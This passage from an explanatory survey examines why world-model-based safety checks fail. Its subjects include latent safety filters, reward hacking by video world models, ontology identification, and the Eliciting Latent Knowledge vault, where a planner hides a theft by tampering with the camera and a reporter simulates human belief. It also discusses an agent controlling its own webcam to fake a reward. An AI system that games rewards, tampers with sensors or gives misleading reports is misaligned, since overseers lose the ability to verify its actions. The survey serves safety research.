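| A separate encoder | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 86% | 72% |

All three filters accepted about 2% of dangerous actions, as intended. But the first filter accepted 15.3% of the actions that were dangerous because of the block, and kept its overall rate near 2% by refusing nearly all the other dangerous actions. It made the same decision for both scenes in all 600 pairs, refusing the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in 116. A filter can therefore satisfy a guarantee about the average danger even if it can't detect one kind of danger at all.

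The separate encoder did best on most measures. With its filter, the planner reached as many goals as it did with no filter, while the share of episodes that ended in a collision fell from 48% to 7%. There were even fewer collisions with the other two filters, but mainly because they stopped the ball so often. Adding the labels to the world model's training made surprisingly little difference.

Two latent states are almost never exactly equal, so Mootz and colleagues also counted near-matches by grouping similar latent states and actions into cells. The *overlap* is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a dangerous one. A filter that makes one decision per cell and refuses every recorded dangerous action must refuse at least that share of the safe actions. The overlap was about 96% for the first design, 95% for the second and 45% for the third. These figures depend on the size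 of the cells. With twice as many cells, the overlap for the separate encoder fell to 37%.

The experiment used one maze and one world model, and the 2% guarantee applies only to actions like the random ones in the recordings. Mootz and colleagues leave the actions a planner proposes to future work, and those are the most likely to exploit a mistake.

All three filters map the current latent state and the proposed action directly to a verdict, without predicting the outcome. When a verdict is wrong, an engineer has no forecast to compare with what happened. The separate encoder makes the filter more accurate, but it doesn't show whether the error was about what the action would lead to or about whether that outcome was safe.

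### Correct rewards on impossible states

Latent safety filters are also vulnerable because their failure classifier learns from latent states that the encoder computed from real images. Computing the safety value requires applying the classifier to states that the dynamics model simulated as well, and some of these may not correspond to any situation that could occur. Nakamura and colleagues limited simulations in the driving task to 25 steps, partly to keep them from drifting too far from the recorded data.

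Talvitie (2018), in *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, had already studied this problem for reward functions. His example is a simple video game in which a spaceship fires at three targets. The player loses 1 point for each shot, and gains 10 for an ordinary hit or 20 for a hit in the middle of the target. An on-screen explosion shows which kind of hit it was.

The world model predicts each pixel of the next image from a small area around that pixel. The area is too small to include both the top of a target and the bullet arriving from below, so the model draws a garbled explosion that never appears in the real game. A reward function could score every real image correctly and still give the garbled one any score. A person who knew the game would probably write a rule that detects the real explosions, and this rule would give the garbled image 0.

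Because of that score, the planner never fires. Suppose the bullet takes five steps to reach the middle of the target, and each step of delay reduces a reward by 10%. In the real game, firing is worth about 20 × 0.9⁵ − 1 = 10.8. With the flawed model and the correct rule, firing appears to be worth −1. Giving the garbled image 20 points would fix this, although that number would make no sense with a different model. The best reward function for planning therefore depends on the world model's errors.

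Talvitie's remedy is to run the model and the real game side by side with the same actions. At each step, the learner pairs the model's simulated image with the reward that the real game gave, and trains the reward function on these pairs. He calls this *hallucinated* training. The theory behind it limits the error in a plan's predicted value to

the sum over steps t of γᵗ⁻¹ × average |real reward − reward given to the simulated state|

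where γ is the discount factor. The proof assumes that the game has no randomness and that the simulated action sequences don't depend on the state.

Talvitie compared three reward functions over 50 trials: the correct hand-written rule, one learned from real images and one learned by hallucinated training. When the model's input covered too little of the screen, the planner failed with the hand-written rule, even with dynamics trained to be more robust to their own errors. With those dynamics and the reward function from hallucinated training, the planner scored about as well as one with a perfect model. Even when the model could in principle be perfect, learned rewards sometimes beat the hand-written rule, because that rule relied on exact patterns that slightly wrong predictions didn't contain.

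This complicates the substitution test, because the part that the test identifies as differing from the truth isn't always the part that engineers have to change. The hand-written rule was already the intended standard, so the test locates the error in the model, and a perfect model would have solved the problem. But Talvitie solved it by changing the reward function, as Seo and colleagues did with their failure classifier.

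Changing the reward function has drawbacks. Talvitie's formula contains no separate term for errors in the predicted states. He notes that dynamics with no relation to the real world could, in principle, give the best reward predictions. Such a model might be good for planning, but a person checking a plan could not make sense of its predictions. Engineers who later improved the model would also have to retrain the reward function.

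Hallucinated training is also harder to use for safety, because it requires data on what really happened after each sequence of actions. Developers could run their dynamics model on recorded actions and give each simulated state the label of the matching real image. But the classifier would learn little about accidents missing from the recordings.

### Training the world model against a flawed reward

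Errors can also pass from the specification to the world model. Some developers fine-tune a video-generating world model with reinforcement learning. The model generates videos of a robot doing a task, a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring videos more likely. The world model can then learn to exploit its reward, just as a policy can.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, trained world models this way with two existing reward models, VideoAlign and UnifiedReward-Flex. The rewards moved within a narrow range, and the videos hardly improved. Li and colleagues found four kinds of video that scored well without showing the robot succeed. In some, blur, shadow or a foreground object hid a physical mistake, and one of these scored 0.79 out of 1. In others, the robot barely moved, the background was simplified, or the robot appeared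 to complete the task by breaking the laws of physics.

These examples show which mistakes the rewards fail to penalize, but not how many of those mistakes came from the training. Training a world model with such rewards could still mislead a planner. Suppose a reward model gives high scores to videos in which blur hides whether a gripper has caught a cup. A world model trained with that reward could learn to predict a successful grasp when the gripper would miss. If a robot acted on this prediction and broke the cup, the substitution test would correctly find a false forecast and a sound safety rule. But if the engineers retrained the world model with the same reward, the fault could come back.

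Li and colleagues replaced the single score with a check that has several steps. An AI model first describes what the video shows, without being given the task. It then compares the description with a fixed list of the task's requirements and rechecks any doubtful frames. A video gets no credit if the evidence shows that the task failed or if something essential isn't visible. Missing information counts against the robot, as it does in Seo and colleagues' filter.

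Li and colleagues tested the reward models on 60 videos in which the robot failed or the result wasn't visible. Both existing reward models gave all 60 a positive score. The new check gave a positive score to none of them with one underlying AI model and to three with another. Without the final rule about failed and unverifiable tasks, those counts were 48 and 51, so most of the improvement came from that rule. The check may do less well on new videos, because these 60 were used while developing it and were labelled by an automatic system.

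Training with the new reward and a method for generating more varied videos raised three world models' scores on a robotics benchmark. Their accuracy on questions about the tasks rose by 0.8, 3.1 and 2.9 percentage points. Another AI model answered those questions from eight frames of each video, so a video containing a mistake that both AI models overlook could still score highly.

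## What does a word like "harm" refer to inside a learned world model?

The water plant's engineers can apply a limit on chlorine because their model has a variable for chlorine at the tap. A learned world model may have no variable for "chlorine", "spill" or "harm". To apply a rule to such a model, developers need a *link*, a function that computes from the model's internal state whether a human concept applies.

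The check then has three parts instead of two. Plan a passes if R(L(M(a))) = "safe", where M(a) is the internal state the model predicts, L is the link, and R is the rule as people would word it. A bad link can let a harmful plan through even if the model predicts the result correctly and the rule prohibits that result.

### Rules with learned terms

In the guaranteed-safe framework, developers write the specification in terms of the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models and specifications on separate scales, by how much safety each approach would provide if it succeeded.

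| Level | World model | Safety specification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions implicit in the training data and the system | None |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The intuitions of a pool of human judges |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people made | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI system |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Handwritten rules for a few manageable properties |
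| 4 | Models formally verified as sound simplifications of physical law | Logical rules whose terms are neural networks |
| 5 | No particular model, because the rule must hold in every possible world | Rules that AI assembles from parts people have audited |
| 6 | | Handwritten rules for comprehensive properties |
| 7 | | A complete account of everything people might want |

A level 4 specification might require that "at every step, the diamond is in the vault". The verifier can check "at every step" exactly, but a neural network determines which internal states count as "the diamond is in the vault". The failure classifiers in latent safety filters similarly determine which states count as "the sweets have spilled". The proof covers only the network's classifications, so if the network classifies a picture of a diamond as a diamond, a verifier can correctly prove that the rule holds even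 when the vault is empty.

A learned model doesn't necessarily organise its internal state around the concepts in a safety rule. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) sorts internal states by six purposes, such as predicting what will happen, remembering the past or showing which changes an agent can control. A state's purpose determines which information it keeps.

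### Translating a goal into a new model

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gave an early account of the problem. An agent's *ontology* is the set of things its model represents. Suppose a programmer tells an agent to keep a room at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent later adopts quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms, and the goal would then refer to nothing in the model. The programmer could define the goal by sensor readings, which stay the same when the model changes, but the agent might then manipulate the readings and leave the room cold.

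De Blanc proposes translating states of the new model into states of the old one, then applying the original goal. He looks for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that let each model imitate the other as closely as possible. If you translate a state into the other model, predict an action's result there and translate that result back, you should get roughly the same answer as predicting it directly in the first model. The two models should also predict similar sensor readings.

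He tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor, which it believes has four squares, and then discovers that the corridor has five. The best translation from ten searches matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and split the new middle square about equally between the old corridor's two inner squares. The right-hand end therefore kept its full value and the other squares had none, as most people would expect.

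The translation was less reliable away from the ends. After a round trip through the old model, the middle square mapped back to itself only about 28% of the time. This didn't matter because the goal concerned the right-hand end. If the goal had been to stand in the old corridor's third square, the translation would have arbitrarily given the middle of the new corridor about half the full value.

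De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It covers only finite-state models that share the same sensors and actions, and it is impractical for large models. The corridor is also a mild case, in which the new model divides the same space more finely. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis from the University of Tartu, argues that such changes are only one category among problems that differ in difficulty and need different methods.

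### Finding diamonds in an unfamiliar model

The Arbital encyclopedia calls the general task *ontology identification*. Its main example is an agent that should make as much diamond as possible. Yudkowsky (2015) explains in *Diamond maximizer* that he chose diamond because it has a precise physical definition (carbon atoms each bound to four other carbon atoms), which avoids the vagueness of a word like "harm".

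Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes two obstacles. People may be wrong about what carbon ultimately consists of, or they may know exactly what a diamond is and still be unable to find one in the agent's model. The article illustrates the second obstacle with AIXI, a theoretical agent with vast computing power that considers every program that could predict its sensor readings. A program that predicts well might contain a detailed model of the world, but the programmers can interpret only its output, such as a predicted webcam image. If they reward images of diamonds, the agent can take control of the webcam and show itself pictures of diamonds.

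The programmers could instead require every program to describe the world as atoms that obey the physics of 1900. They could then count the carbon atoms with the right bonds. But quantum experiments would give results that such physics can't easily explain. The simplest explanation left would be that a giant computer, made of atoms that obey the physics of 1900, is simulating quantum physics and controlling the agent's webcam. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the imagined universe outside the simulation.

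Choosing a link can also require a value judgement. An agent that learns about neutrons has to decide whether diamond made of carbon-14, which is heavier than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds, still counts as diamond. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee counts as a person. People may know all the relevant facts about its brain and still disagree.

There may be no correct link between a word like "harm" and anything inside the learned model. *Natural Latents* (2025) notes, following the philosopher Quine, that two models can make the same predictions with completely different internal structures. The paper gives mathematical conditions that guarantee that one agent's concepts can be worked out from another's, and the guarantee holds approximately when the conditions are approximately met. This is encouraging, but developers would have to show that the concepts in a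 safety rule meet the conditions.

### The vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that protects a diamond by operating a vault full of complicated machinery. A learned predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. A planner searches for sequences whose predicted video looks good to people.

Some of these sequences let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond. A predictor that forecasts the video correctly probably represents the tampering in its internal state. The crucial fact is therefore present, unlike in the encoder that gave a safe situation and a dangerous one the same latent state.

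Developers therefore train a *reporter*, a network that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They train it on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it will also answer correctly when they aren't. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce:

- A *direct translator* finds the predictor's representation of the diamond and reports where the diamond is.
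- A *human simulator* takes the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would believe.

The direct translator and the human simulator both give the right answers in training, so nothing in the data favours the direct translator. If the labellers make a mistake, the human simulator scores better because it copies the mistake. But when a theft is invisible on camera, the human simulator answers that the diamond is still in the vault.

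More labelled data may not be enough. A person could operate the vault, deliberately fool the other observers and then label the data truthfully, but a reporter could still pass by simulating a more careful observer, and miss an attack based on physics that people don't understand. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but training a predictor may be a much more efficient way to discover patterns than working out explanations for people. People could adopt the predictor's own model instead, but that model might have no concept of a diamond.

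Christiano and colleagues also consider penalising complicated reporters. This could favour a direct translator, which needs only something like a dictionary, over a human simulator, which has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But a bigger predictor may need a bigger dictionary, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. If the predictor tracks atoms, even counting the people in a room could take a very complicated function. They think penalising slow reporters is more promising, because a direct translator can reuse the predictor's work, while a human simulator has to interpret the video from scratch.

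"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" rejects any method that fails in even one plausible case, so its argument doesn't show that ordinary training usually produces human simulators. It also leaves open whether ontology identification makes up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty in getting honest answers from a model.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a more general form of the obstacle, in which developers can't give direct feedback on answers about things they can't observe, so the training objective can't depend directly on those things. But what people can observe may change. Neptune was unobservable for most astronomers until Johann Galle had access to a suitable telescope, and a hidden weight sensor under the diamond could expose some thefts. Christiano and colleagues recommend independent sensors but don't want to rely on them, since a capable enough planner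 might fool those too.

### Which part failed?

Suppose the planner picks the hidden theft, the human simulator reports that the diamond is in the vault, and the check approves the plan. The predictor was right about both the video and the theft, and so was the rule that the diamond must stay in the vault. The only error was in how the human simulator connected the rule to the prediction.

The substitution test assumes that the model and the rule describe outcomes in the same terms. Here the link supplies those terms, so the test's result depends on whether the link counts as part of the model or part of the rule.

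| The link belongs to | Check with a perfect model | Check with a perfect specification | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The specification | Pass | Reject | Specification exploitation |
| The world model | Reject | Pass | Model exploitation |

If the link belongs to the specification, the rule means "a person watching the camera would believe that the diamond is in the vault", and the theft satisfies it even with a perfect model. If the link belongs to the world model, the model outputs the false statement "the diamond is in the vault", an error that a perfect model would correct. Asking people to review the prediction doesn't resolve this, because they would see the same convincing video.

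If we count the link as part of the specification, worst-case planning doesn't help when the link is faulty, because the planner uses the same link to evaluate every model's predictions. This view also assumes that one link works for all the models, which is unlikely if each model learned its own internal code.

If the link is part of the world model, each model needs its own link for each concept. A set of ten models would need 50 links for safety rules that use five concepts. In one model, "the diamond is in the vault" might depend on the diamond's position, and in another on the camera image, so the same rule would mean different things in different models. Worst-case planning would block the theft if even one model predicted it and had a correct link. But if people labelled the training data for every link by watching the same videos, all the links could learn to simulate those people.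 Adding a perfect model to the set would not guarantee that the theft is blocked unless that model's link was also correct.

De Blanc wanted the programmer to define the goal in one understandable model and translate it automatically into every other model before turning the agent on, so that the goal would keep a single meaning. This replaces many separately trained links with one translation method, but a fault in that method could affect the goal in every other model.

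Christiano and colleagues point out that a link that works with many predictors may be the wrong kind. A direct translator depends on details of one predictor, such as whether its 38th and 187th variables are equal, and gives nonsense when attached to another. A human simulator needs only the predicted video, so it can work with any predictor that produces one. Developers who choose a link because it gives sensible answers with many predictors could therefore end up with a human simulator. Penalising such links doesn't fully solve the problem, because a human simulator could learn to recognise the intended predictor and answer nonsensically with any other.

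Either classification can be consistent, but the engineers can't tell from either one what to repair. They have to find a better link, because a more accurate predictor would still have a faulty reporter and the rule doesn't need rewording. Most of that task is factual, since the diamond's location doesn't depend on anyone's values. Some cases need a judgement, such as when a thief replaces the diamond's atoms one at a time over many years. Christiano and colleagues leave such borderline cases aside.

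### Reading truth from a language model

Researchers have tested links of this kind on language models by training a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's internal numbers whether a statement is true. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites earlier work in which probes recovered correct answers even when the model's output was wrong. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on limited labelled data worked reasonably well on new questions, and suggested that probes could help with the problem in the vault.

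Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) show these limits more clearly in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. They tested four models with about 2 to 9 billion parameters, mainly a 32-layer Llama model. They trained a separate probe at each layer and measured how often it rated a random true statement above a random false one. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that always reverses the order scores 0.

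Probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect on such statements from the fourth layer onwards. On statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the same probes scored close to 0 between layers 4 and 10. A probe would do this if it detected whether the city and country belonged together, because adding "not" changes whether the statement is true without changing that association. In the middle layers, the probes worked well on both kinds of statement. Testing an early-layer probe only on statements without "not" would not have revealed the problem.

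Harder questions caused a different failure. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on statements about how many cities in a list are in a given country.

| Probe trained on | Score on lists of five cities |
|---|---|
| Lists of two cities | 0.57 |
| Lists of five cities | 0.82 |

The second score shows that the model's internal state contained useful information about the longer lists, but the probe trained on shorter lists mostly failed to find it. The developers of the vault's reporter take the same risk when they train it on easy questions and rely on it for hard ones.

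Probes for simple facts also relied on an almost entirely different combination of the model's activations when the prompt asked whether a statement was correct instead of just presenting it. Adding the question sometimes improved results. Probes trained on sums with one operation averaged 0.96 on simple facts without the question and 1.0 with it.

The models are small, and the researchers used only simple probes on the last symbol of each statement, so a more complex probe might do better. Longer lists also made the statements longer, which could have affected the results. But the researchers didn't choose statements to fool the probes, and a planner's search could find plans that a probe gets wrong.

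### Models that people can audit

Developers can avoid much of this problem by using models and rules whose terms people have defined and checked. If an audited model of the vault has a variable for the diamond's position, the rule can refer to that variable directly. A plan that moves the diamond then fails the check, whatever the camera shows. On Dalrymple and colleagues' scales, this approach needs a world model at level 3 or above and a specification that doesn't rely on unexplained neural networks.

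This approach limits accuracy and scope. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that people can build accurate enough models by hand for systems that deal with human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems. They think there may sometimes be an unavoidable trade-off between how well people can understand a model and how well it predicts. Handwritten rules at level 3 cover only a few properties, while comprehensive ones at level 6 take a lot of work.

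An audited model can also leave out the mechanism that makes a plan dangerous. Suppose a theft relies on an unknown fault in the vault's electronics. A learned predictor might represent the fault and the missing diamond, but the reporter might misread them. An audited model without the fault would predict that the diamond stays where it is. The theft would go undetected in both cases, but the audited model's error is an ordinary false prediction. Worst-case planning can guard against this error if another model in the set includes the fault. The variable for the diamond's position can keep the same meaning in both audited models.

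Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a compromise in which language models write the world model as a human-readable program. Familiar variable names would help an auditor, but a variable called "diamond_present" might still depend only on the camera image, so the auditor would have to check how the program calculates it. They also suggest favouring learned theories that can be translated into ordinary language and back with little error. But even a small average error could matter if it affects a concept in the safety rule. De Blanc's translation, for example, preserved the ends of the corridor but blurred the middle.

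Christiano and colleagues agree that developers could avoid the problem by not building systems that choose plans people can't understand. But they expect that if such systems turn out to be very effective, people will have strong incentives to build them, and someone may use them despite the risk.
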